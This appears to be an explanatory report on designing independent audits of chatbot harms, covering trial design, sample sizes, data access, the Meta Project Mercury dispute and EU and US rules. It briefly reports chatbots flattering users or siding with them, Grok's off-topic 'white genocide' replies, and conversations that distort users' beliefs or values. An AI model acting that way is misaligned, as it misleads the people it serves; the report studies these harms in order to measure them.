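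A holdout comparison is valid only if the updates are the sole difference between the groups. This condition fails if the old version gets worse with age. For example, its knowledge of recent events may go out of date, so the new version could look better at correcting false beliefs just because its training data are newer. The condition also fails if people in the holdout use the new version elsewhere. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports signs of outside AI use by about 13% of the control group. If 13% of the auditor's holdout group got the full effect of the new version elsewhere, the measured effect would shrink by 13%, and the trial would need about a third more people to detect it as reliably.

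*SQR* (2018), a guide to online experiments, warns that companies usually end long holdouts without learning anything from them. It advises starting one only with a clear objective.

### Outcomes and a published plan

To measure false beliefs, the auditor asks people before the trial how likely each of 40 statements is to be true. Half are false, and all concern subjects users often raise with the chatbot, such as diets and investments. The main outcome is people's later confidence in the false statements they already leaned toward believing, since an agreeable chatbot may mostly strengthen existing opinions. Ratings picked for being high tend to fall when people answer again, but this happens in every group, so it doesn't bias the comparison. The auditor also checks the true statements, because confidence in those would rise too if the chatbot made people surer of everything.

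Dependence is harder to measure. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that existing scales of AI dependence did not match participants' own reports of being dependent. The auditor instead asks people in the experiment how much they want to use the chatbot over the next week and compares their answers with their usage logs, because regularly using it more than they wanted to is closer to dependence than using it a lot.

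The trial would still provide little evidence about severe cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of users active in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. In a group of 4,300 people, that is about six. Detecting a doubling of the rate would take about 15,700 people per group, so for this outcome the auditor would need to automatically screen logs from a much larger holdout.

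Before assigning participants to groups, the auditor publishes the survey questions, the statistical method, the rules for excluding people, the subgroups to examine and the amount of harm that would count as too much. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) notes that looking for effects after collecting the data greatly increases the risk of false discoveries. An audit needs this protection more than most research does, because the company would prefer a finding of no harm and the auditor may be hoping to detect some. If the plan has to change, the auditor reports the change and gives the results under both the original and revised plans.

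The guidelines for AI trials also recommend a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% for new claims, which would require about 70% more people for the same power. Without a larger sample, the auditor would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real harms, which is a bad tradeoff when the purpose is to protect users. The guidelines allow a looser threshold for large trials with a registered plan, so this audit can keep the threshold at 5%.

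### Setting a limit on harm

The auditor decides that an average harm of 0.05 SD on either outcome would be too much. Detecting an effect of that size takes about 6,300 people per group, by the rule of 15.7 / d² (15.7 / 0.0025).

Adjusting for people's answers to the first survey can cut this number roughly in half, because much of the variation in their final answers comes from differences that existed at the start. If the first and last answers have a correlation of r, the required sample is multiplied by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.7, this factor is 0.51, and the auditor needs about 3,200 people per group. Over six months the correlation might fall to 0.5, which would raise the requirement to about 4,700.

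Since a nonsignificant result doesn't rule out harm, the auditor uses a non-inferiority test, which asks whether the data exclude harm above the limit. The new version passes on an outcome only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies below 0.05 SD of harm. Suppose the trial is large enough for an interval of plus or minus 0.03 SD:

- An estimated harm of 0.01 SD has an interval from −0.02 to 0.04, so the version passes.
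- An estimate of 0.025 SD has an interval from −0.005 to 0.055. The trial has neither found harm nor ruled out too much of it.
- An estimate of 0.04 SD has an interval from 0.01 to 0.07. The version does some harm, though perhaps less than the limit.

Under this rule, a company that wants its product to pass has a reason to support a large and careful trial.

Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe how Spotify uses such tests to guard against side effects of new features. They show that when a product has to pass every test, the significance threshold needs no correction for the number of tests, because a version that is too harmful on one outcome must still pass that outcome's test, and adding other tests doesn't make this easier. However, a harmless version can fail by chance. With 80% power on each of two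 independent outcomes, it would pass both only 64% of the time. Raising the power to 90% on each makes that at least 80%, but requires about a third more people.

| Cumulative step | People per group |
|---|---|
| Detect or rule out 0.05 SD with 80% power | 6,300 |
| Adjust for the first survey (correlation 0.7) | 3,200 |
| Raise power to 90% because both outcomes must pass | 4,300 |
| Allow for 30% dropping out | 6,100 |

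With three groups, each trial needs about 18,400 people, and the trials of new and existing users together need nearly 37,000. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* paid people $22.25 for completing all its surveys. At that rate, survey payments for the audit would total at most about $820,000.

To announce harm, rather than just withhold a pass, the auditor has to correct for the number of outcomes. The simplest way is to test each of the two at 2.5% instead of 5%. For a longer list of secondary outcomes, the auditor can use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, as the AI deactivation study did. With ten outcomes, the auditor ranks the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.5%, the next with 1%, and so on up to 5%. The largest p-value that meets its threshold counts as a finding, and so do all the smaller ones. Under standard assumptions, this keeps the expected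 share of findings that are false to at most 5%. The procedure misses fewer real effects than testing all ten outcomes at 0.5%, but it is more likely to produce at least one false alarm.

### Stopping early

A six-month trial should stop at three months if the new version is clearly hurting people by then. But each extra look at the data adds a chance of a false alarm. If the auditor tests at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points, a harmless product would fail about 14% of the time. A common remedy is to stop early only if the p-value is very small, such as below 0.001, and to keep almost the full 5% for the final analysis.

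That remedy suits average survey scores. For suicide attempts or psychotic episodes, waiting for such strong evidence would be wrong, and the plan should require a review if one group has even slightly more of them. A board independent of both the company and the auditor would look at these results while the trial runs. The guidelines for AI trials also recommend watching dropouts, since people may be leaving one group because the product is making them feel worse. The board should not end the trial early just because it has seen no harm, as dependence may take months to develop. If it stops the trial because of harm, the estimate of that harm will probably be too high.

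### When users choose their own version

Some companies let users pick a model from a menu but won't let an auditor assign one. In that case, the auditor could use an encouragement design, inviting a random half of participants to try the new version, much as the French trial asked people to confide in a chatbot. Suppose 70% of the invited people and 20% of the others use it, and the invited group ends up 0.025 SD more certain of false beliefs. Dividing by the 50-point difference in use gives an effect of 0.05 SD on the people who switched because of the invitation.

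This calculation assumes that the invitation affects beliefs only by getting people to use the new version, a condition that *Adaptive Experimentation When You Can't Experiment* (2024) states. An invitation that promised "more accurate answers" would violate this assumption by making people trust the chatbot more, whichever version they used. The method also assumes that nobody avoids the new version because of the invitation. As in the French trial, the result leaves out people who would have used the product anyway, who may be the most attached to it.

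Encouragement also requires a larger sample. An invitation that changes the behavior of half the people halves the average effect, which quadruples the required sample from 6,300 to about 25,000 per group, or from 3,200 to about 12,800 with the first survey. If only 17.1% responded, as in the medical trial in *Directional AI Advice*, the auditor would need 34 times as many people as with perfect compliance.

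Researchers can use encouragement to study things they can't assign directly. For example, *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* (2014) describes a way to test whether getting comments makes people use Facebook more. Researchers can't make someone's friends comment, but they can hide the comment box behind a click for a random share of those friends.

### Staggered releases

If the company releases the new version in some countries before others, the auditor can compare how much outcomes change in the two sets of countries. In 2023, for example, Change.org gave petition writers in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool 11 weeks before those in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) found that the tool made the median petition about 54 words longer but no more successful.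 The share of petitions that got a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points relative to Australia, with an interval from −6.4 to 1.3.

The comparison assumes that outcomes in all four countries would have followed parallel trends without the tool. Corpus and colleagues checked that trends had been parallel before the release, and they got similar results when they added New Zealand and India as comparison countries. But earlier trends can't rule out a local shock during the 11 weeks. Australia held a national referendum that October, for instance, which could have changed what people there petitioned about.

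Choosing the release order by lottery largely solves this problem. *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption* (Athey and Imbens, 2018) shows that the standard comparison gives an unbiased estimate of a weighted average of the effects when release dates are random. *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs* (2021) shows how outcomes from before the release can make these estimates more precise. A company that already plans to release a product in waves loses little by drawing the order at random. But the comparison ends when the last region gets the new version, so a release spread over eight weeks can't show what happens after six months.

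### Outages, bans and withdrawals

Accidental outages can sometimes serve as natural experiments. In *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, Xiaoxue He used 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 to study how access affects small investors' trading. The study compared trading in each stock during an outage with that at the same time of day on the five previous trading days. This works if the timing of outages is unrelated to the market. It would fail if, say, big news made people both trade more and overload ChatGPT. Outages can show how people's behavior changes within minutes, but a few hours without a chatbot is too short to test whether it has changed anyone's beliefs.

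Bans last longer, but people get around them. Italy blocked ChatGPT in spring 2023, and *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found a sharp but brief drop in programmers' output. The drop was probably brief because users soon found ways past the block. *Beyond Code* (2025) explains that counting those users as cut off makes the ban's estimated effect too small.

The withdrawal of a model that people love could help an auditor study dependence. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025 and then, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), restored it for paying users after a backlash. In late January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT about two weeks later. An auditor could compare GPT-4o's regular users with other users before and after the retirement, assuming that the two groups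 would otherwise have changed in the same way. The comparison could mislead because the regular users had chosen the model and had time to prepare for losing it.

A bigger problem is that withdrawing a product measures the effect of losing it. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), users said that losing GPT-4o ruined work routines they had built around it. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) studied users' mental health after Replika, a companion app, suddenly removed erotic roleplay, and the researchers expected reactions like mourning. Distress after a withdrawal is evidence of attachment, but it doesn't show that people were worse off while they had the product.

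### Consent and suspected harm

Company tests often rely on the terms of service for consent, as Kalra's experiment in India did. An auditor who asks people about their beliefs and links the answers to their logs needs explicit consent. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) lists what this involves, including a knowing choice to opt in, a real way to leave, and information from the researchers about the study's nature and results. To limit demand effects, the auditor can tell participants that they may get different versions and that the study is about how chatbots affect people, without naming the suspected harm. At the end, the auditor explains the full purpose and corrects the false statements in the survey.

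People who consent to an experiment may differ from those who refuse. An auditor could address this by randomly assigning all users to versions of the model, as companies already do, and asking for volunteers only for the surveys. The logs would then cover everyone, though the survey results would still come from volunteers.

Some updates are too important to withhold. If the new version responds better to people who mention suicide, more people could die if a holdout group keeps getting the old responses. Lubin and colleagues would exempt such changes from a holdout. In this audit, every group gets the safer responses, so the trial cannot measure their effect.

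Even if participants consent, an auditor may not be justified in exposing them to a suspected harm. Someone prone to delusions may not recognize the risk when agreeing to take part, and participants would bear that risk mainly for the benefit of others. Such a trial is easier to defend when experts are unsure whether the new version is worse, and harder to defend as the evidence of serious harm gets stronger.

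Removing the behavior often avoids this problem. If the new version is already public, the auditor can give a random half of participants a version without the behavior and leave the rest with the public one. The trial then exposes nobody to more of the suspected harm than they would have encountered without it. Among existing users, the trial would miss any effect that continues after the behavior is removed. But the auditor can also give half of the new users the adjusted version from their first conversation. Comparing them with other new users would capture lasting effects too, as would a trial that introduced the behavior.

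One can still object that the auditor is watching the half without the adjustment come to harm. Withholding it from them is defensible only while it is uncertain whether the adjustment helps, and only if people in crisis get help whichever version they have. The adjustment might also take away something people value or rely on. Once the results show that it makes people better off, the company should give it to everyone.

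## What data an auditor would need, and who controls it

Even if a company lets an auditor assign users to different versions of a chatbot, the company keeps most of the records of what happened to those users. It also knows which tests it has already run and what the results were. A lawsuit has revealed one such test at Meta, Project Mercury, which was a pilot study of leaving Facebook.

### Project Mercury

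Meta's researchers worked with Nielsen, a survey firm, to measure the effects of deactivating Facebook. The project began in 2019, according to Legal Reader's *Lawsuit* (2025). Lawyers for US school districts suing Meta and other social media companies described the results in a court filing, which became public in November 2025. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that the lawyers quoted internal documents, according to which people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely and compared themselves less with others.

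The lawyers allege that Meta then called off further work and told its staff that negative media coverage had tainted the findings. They quote one employee who thought the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and another who worried that keeping bad results quiet would look like the tobacco companies' silence about cigarettes. The lawyers also allege that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

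Meta says it ended the study because the method had failed. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the pilot tested whether researchers could overcome expectation effects, in which people feel better after quitting because they expect to. He said they could not, and that the pilot showed only that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better without it.

Suppose half of the participants believe Facebook is bad for them and improve by 0.2 SD when they leave, while the other half don't change. The believers may have improved because they expected to, or they may have been right that Facebook was bad for them. A researcher who knew only what people believed beforehand couldn't tell which.

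Published research doesn't resolve the dispute either. Meta funded the 2020 deactivation experiment by Allcott and colleagues, so it did not avoid all research of this kind. But that experiment left out the effect of the first week away, which Mercury measured.

To judge Mercury, outsiders would need to know how many people took part, how many dropped out, how large the effects were and whether Meta had decided in advance what would count as failure. The filing became public without the underlying documents, which Meta had asked the court to strike.

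### What the courts have decided

The court cases have not settled who is right about Mercury. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used their platforms compulsively as a child, but that verdict concerned only her injuries. A judge denied the companies a new trial in June, and they say they will appeal, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta, Google, and others lawsuits (re minors’ social media addiction, USA)*.

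A New Mexico jury came closer to the school districts' allegation when it found that Meta had hidden the full extent of its apps' harm to mental health. The jury imposed $375 million and a judge added $567 million, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. But a verdict that a company concealed harm doesn't show whether a particular pilot was sound.

Most of the other prominent cases have ended in settlements. A Kentucky school district whose lawsuit was chosen as a test case from about 1,200 similar ones settled in May 2026 (Fortune, 2026). In August, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims by 52 attorneys general of US states and territories, without admitting wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). A federal judge soon approved the deal (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social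 Media Harms*). At the end of October, Meta settled with the remaining teenager suing it in the second Los Angeles trial, but thousands of lawsuits against social media companies were still pending (Claims Journal, 2026, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*).

### Why access on request is not enough

Researchers can't request a study they don't know exists. The public learned of these results about five years later, and only because the school districts' lawyers could force Meta to hand over documents. The academics in Meta's 2020 election project had a similar problem because they depended on the company to tell them what data it had.

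If a company can drop studies after seeing the results, the remaining studies can mislead even if each one is sound. Suppose that leaving a product improves well-being by 0.10 SD, and the company runs many pilots with 390 people per group. Chance errors would typically be about 0.07 SD. If the company drops every pilot with an estimated improvement above 0.10 SD, about half will remain, and their average estimate will be about 0.04 SD. An auditor who received complete data from the remaining pilots would still underestimate the harm by more than half.

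A register of the company's tests would help an auditor know which abandoned tests to ask about. Before each test of users' well-being, the company would record the question, the outcomes it planned to measure, the planned sample and the reasons that would justify stopping. It would later add the result, or the reason the test ended. The company could still abandon a flawed pilot.

### Six kinds of records

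| Record | What it is for | Can outsiders get it without the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment records | Checking who was supposed to get each version | Only for experiments they run themselves |
| Exposure logs | Checking which version and features people actually got | Partly, from volunteers' browsers and accounts |
| Dated changes to the model, its instructions and its filters | Knowing what the experiment tested | Partly, from announcements and repeated test messages |
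| Results of the company's own tests | Finding effects and problems the company already knows about | Rarely, unless the company publishes them or a court forces it to |
| Conversations, or summaries of them | Finding out how the chatbot might cause harm | Yes, from volunteers |
| Links between logs and surveys | Connecting use of the chatbot with people's lives outside it | Yes, for volunteers who provide both |

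Assignment records should include everyone the company assigned, not just those who stayed. If a computer assigns 10,000 people by coin flip, each group should have about 5,000, give or take 100. If the auditor receives records for 5,200 people in one group and 4,800 in the other, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 16,000 experiments. The company's software may have failed to record people who quit one version early, which would bias the comparison.

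An auditor would need exposure logs to check whether people used the model version they were assigned. Someone assigned to an older version may switch models from a menu, or the company's software may send hard questions to a different model. Without the logs, the auditor couldn't tell whether a small difference between the groups means that the versions have similar effects or that people mostly used the same one.

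The record of changes has to include edits to the system prompt as well as new models. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the developer adds to every conversation, and editing it can change a chatbot's behavior within hours. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt and then began publishing Grok's prompts. An auditor comparing Grok users' attitudes before and after the change would have needed to know its date.

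Outsiders can detect some changes in a chatbot by repeatedly sending it the same test messages. For example, if its rate of siding with the user rises from 30% to 40%, an auditor needs about 350 messages before the change and 350 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But the version of a model that developers offer to programmers often lacks the instructions and memory that the consumer app uses, so the auditor has to test the app itself. The auditor will miss a change that affects only certain users unless the test accounts resemble theirs.

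### What volunteers can provide

In a data donation, users download their records from a service and give them to researchers. European data protection law entitles people to a copy of their personal data, and ChatGPT lets users export their conversations. Donated histories can cover years of use on all of a person's devices. However, people can delete embarrassing conversations before they donate, and researchers can't estimate how common harm is from people who volunteer because a chatbot harmed them.

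Browser extensions record what people see as it happens, so researchers don't have to rely on what users choose to keep, but the extensions usually miss phone apps. Researchers can also pay a panel of people to use a chatbot that the researchers run, which gives them complete logs and control over how participants are assigned to conditions. But people may treat a research chatbot differently from the one they normally use.

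Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected about a million ChatGPT conversations for *WildChat* by offering free access through their own website to people who agreed to share their chats. This is a large sample for researchers outside an AI company, but free access may have attracted people who use chatbots in unusual ways, and the data don't show how users' lives changed.

Donations can also help an auditor check a company's logs. If 500 participants donate their histories and the auditor finds no mismatch with the company's records, the share of similar people whose records contain a mismatch is probably below 0.6% (3 / 500, a standard approximation for the upper limit of a 95% interval). This check doesn't cover people who refused to donate, and it can't detect data missing from both the logs and the donated histories.

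### What large samples of conversations show

Companies can analyze far more conversations than outsiders can. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to look for emotional content in more than three million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, which helps in deciding whom to study.

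Most chatbot use is practical. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified 1.9% of messages as about relationships or personal reflection. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) classified 2.9% of conversations as emotional or personal. The studies used different categories, and one counted messages while the other counted conversations, so the figures don't show that Claude's users are more emotional.

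The most detailed search for harm is Anthropic's 2026 study of disempowerment by Sharma and colleagues. Besides distorted beliefs about reality, they looked for conversations in which Claude might distort people's values or lead them to act against their own judgment. They found a severe risk of distorted values in about one conversation in 2,100, and a severe risk of people acting against their own judgment in about one in 6,000. In conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025.

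It is unclear why risky conversations became more common. The newer models may have behaved worse, or people may have brought more personal problems to Claude. If 8% of personal conversations and 1% of all others are risky, an increase in the personal share from 5% to 10% would raise the overall rate from 1.35% to 1.7%, even if the chatbot behaved exactly as before. The people who rate conversations may also have changed.

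Rates this low are also sensitive to classification errors. Sharma and colleagues flagged about 1,140 of 1.5 million conversations (0.076%) for a severe risk of distorting reality. If their software wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 2,000, about 750 of those flags would be false. An auditor would need to check a sample of the flagged conversations, and a much larger sample of the unflagged ones to estimate how many the software missed.

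Even with perfect classification, an auditor couldn't tell what would have happened without the chatbot. The Anthropic study of emotional conversations found that users tended to express slightly more positive feelings by the end. But people in the French trial enjoyed their conversations and still ended up lonelier than the control group. An auditor couldn't detect a result like that from logs, because they contain neither a comparison group nor a record of how much time people spent alone.

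### European access rules

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers the strongest legal right to a company's data. Article 40 applies to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which can order the company to provide data, including non-public data. They must study risks to society in the EU, which include harm to mental health. They must also belong to a research organization and be independent of commercial interests, which would rule out a commercial auditor working for the company.

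This access could help researchers detect harm. The detailed rules list examples of data they can request, such as individual users' exposure to content and the results of A/B tests. A researcher could therefore use Article 40 to study an experiment that a company has already run, but not to order a new one or choose who gets which feed.

The first disputes were over public data, such as posts anyone can read, which companies have had to share for longer than nonpublic data. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. Researchers have been able to apply for nonpublic data since late October 2025, but the regulator can take up to 80 working days to decide on an application. By then, a company could have withdrawn an update as short-lived as OpenAI's sycophantic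 version of GPT-4o, and researchers would have to rely on whatever records the company had kept.

Companies can ask the regulator to change a request if they don't have the data or if sharing them would seriously threaten security or trade secrets. They must then propose another way to provide what the researcher needs. This is better than a right to refuse, but it gives companies a chance to delay and narrow the request.

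The Act can cover a chatbot that is part of a designated platform. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into X's use of Grok on its platform. A separate chatbot is covered only if the Commission designates it. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold. But crossing the threshold doesn't trigger the Act's duties, which begin four months after designation. A designation limited to search might not cover a conversation in which ChatGPT doesn't search for anything, such as one about a divorce.

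Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, to distort their behavior in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies even if the distortion is an effect of the system and not its objective.

Part of the legal test is whether people made a decision they would not otherwise have made. A field experiment is the best way to find out, but the ban gives auditors no right to run one. A regulator might have to rely on internal documents, complaints and tests with simulated users. These are better evidence of what a chatbot does than of how it affects people.

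The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots, to keep technical documentation. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code that many developers have signed lists harmful manipulation as one of the risks to assess. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model through the developer's programming interface, or to its source code. The experts could run thousands of test conversations, such as the paired messages that Jiang and colleagues used to test for exploitation, but they would have no power to assign the company's users to different versions.

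### American commitments and court orders

In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to the Reuters story *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

The companies' promise to hire auditors is voluntary and doesn't by itself entitle the auditors to any particular data. An auditor who checks whether a company follows its own safety procedures may never need to know how its users are doing. The companies could let their auditors run experiments, but the promise doesn't require it.

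Regulators can compel companies to provide information. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. Such an order could uncover a study like Mercury, but the information goes to the agency rather than to independent researchers, and the order doesn't create a comparison group.

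Meta's settlement with the attorneys general goes further than the voluntary commitments in one respect. Bansal and Hendrix report that an independent auditor, approved by both sides, will have access to Meta's staff, systems, raw data and internal documents. The auditor can take concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding.

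The auditor's job is to check whether Meta carries out the changes it agreed to, such as limits on late-night use. The settlement as described doesn't give the auditor the power to run experiments. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit that works on social media, expects the audit reports to be confidential. If so, parents and outside researchers would have to trust the attorneys general to notice problems in the data and act on them.

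The settlement may still help outsiders run their own experiments. Meta has to let teenagers switch to a chronological feed that isn't personalized. With consent from the teenagers and their parents, researchers could invite a random half of a group to switch and compare the two halves. They wouldn't need data from Meta, although its logs would be a more reliable record of who had switched.

### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

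Conversations with chatbots can contain medical details, confessions and other people's secrets. A user who agrees to share a conversation about a partner's drinking can't consent for the partner. Giving an auditor millions of full conversations would put many people at risk in order to answer questions that usually require much less data.

Alternatively, software can read the conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for this. A language model summarizes each conversation, leaving out identifying details, and the system groups similar summaries together. Analysts see descriptions only of groups with enough users. A company can then find patterns it hadn't thought to look for, and its staff don't have to read people's chats.

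The same protection can hide rare harms. In a trial with 4,300 people per group, a problem that affects one user in 300 would involve about 14 people. A rule that withholds any pattern with fewer than 100 users would hide it from the auditor. The auditor could ask the company to search a larger set of logs, or ask the 14 people for permission to read their conversations.

Differential privacy involves a similar tradeoff. It adds random noise to published figures so that nobody can learn much about any one person, and the noise has little effect on averages over large samples. With a common setting, the noise in the average of 4,300 ratings on a 100-point scale would typically be about 0.02 points (100 / 4,300). For the average of 14 ratings, it would be about 7 points, enough to hide a substantial effect.

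The auditor can make the main comparison without taking copies of any conversations. The auditor could assign participants to groups, give each one a random code and keep the survey answers. The company would keep the logs under the same codes. The auditor's programs would join the answers and logs in a secure system run by an outside organization, and only group results would leave it. The auditor should write the analysis code and be able to inspect the raw records inside the system. If the company's staff do all the work, a mistake in how they count messages or define an active user could go unnoticed.

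Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold data from an auditor than from the public. The auditor can measure a model's effect on users without its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and can refer to the versions by code names. Some details need to stay secret, such as how a filter detects people trying to get around it. When a change involves such details, the company could publish its date and general purpose immediately and give the details only to the auditor. But the effects on users, the uncertainty around them and any limits the company placed on the audit should be public. Otherwise the company could publicize only favorable audits.

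Cost is a bigger obstacle for small developers than for large ones. Survey payments for an audit with 37,000 participants would total at most about $820,000, less than a hundredth of one percent of the $12 billion that Meta is guaranteed to pay under its settlement. The audited company would also have to keep an old model running, maintain the logs and pay engineers to prepare the data. A small company might not be able to afford that, or might have too few users for a precise result. Regulators could require full experiments only from the largest services and ask smaller ones to provide a record of changes and let auditors send test messages.

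If the company pays, it should not be able to choose the auditor on its own or stop the payments when the results look bad. It could pay the full cost into a fund before the trial starts, and a regulator could choose the auditor. The company could still point out errors before publication, as Meta did in the 2020 project, but the auditor would decide whether to accept the corrections.
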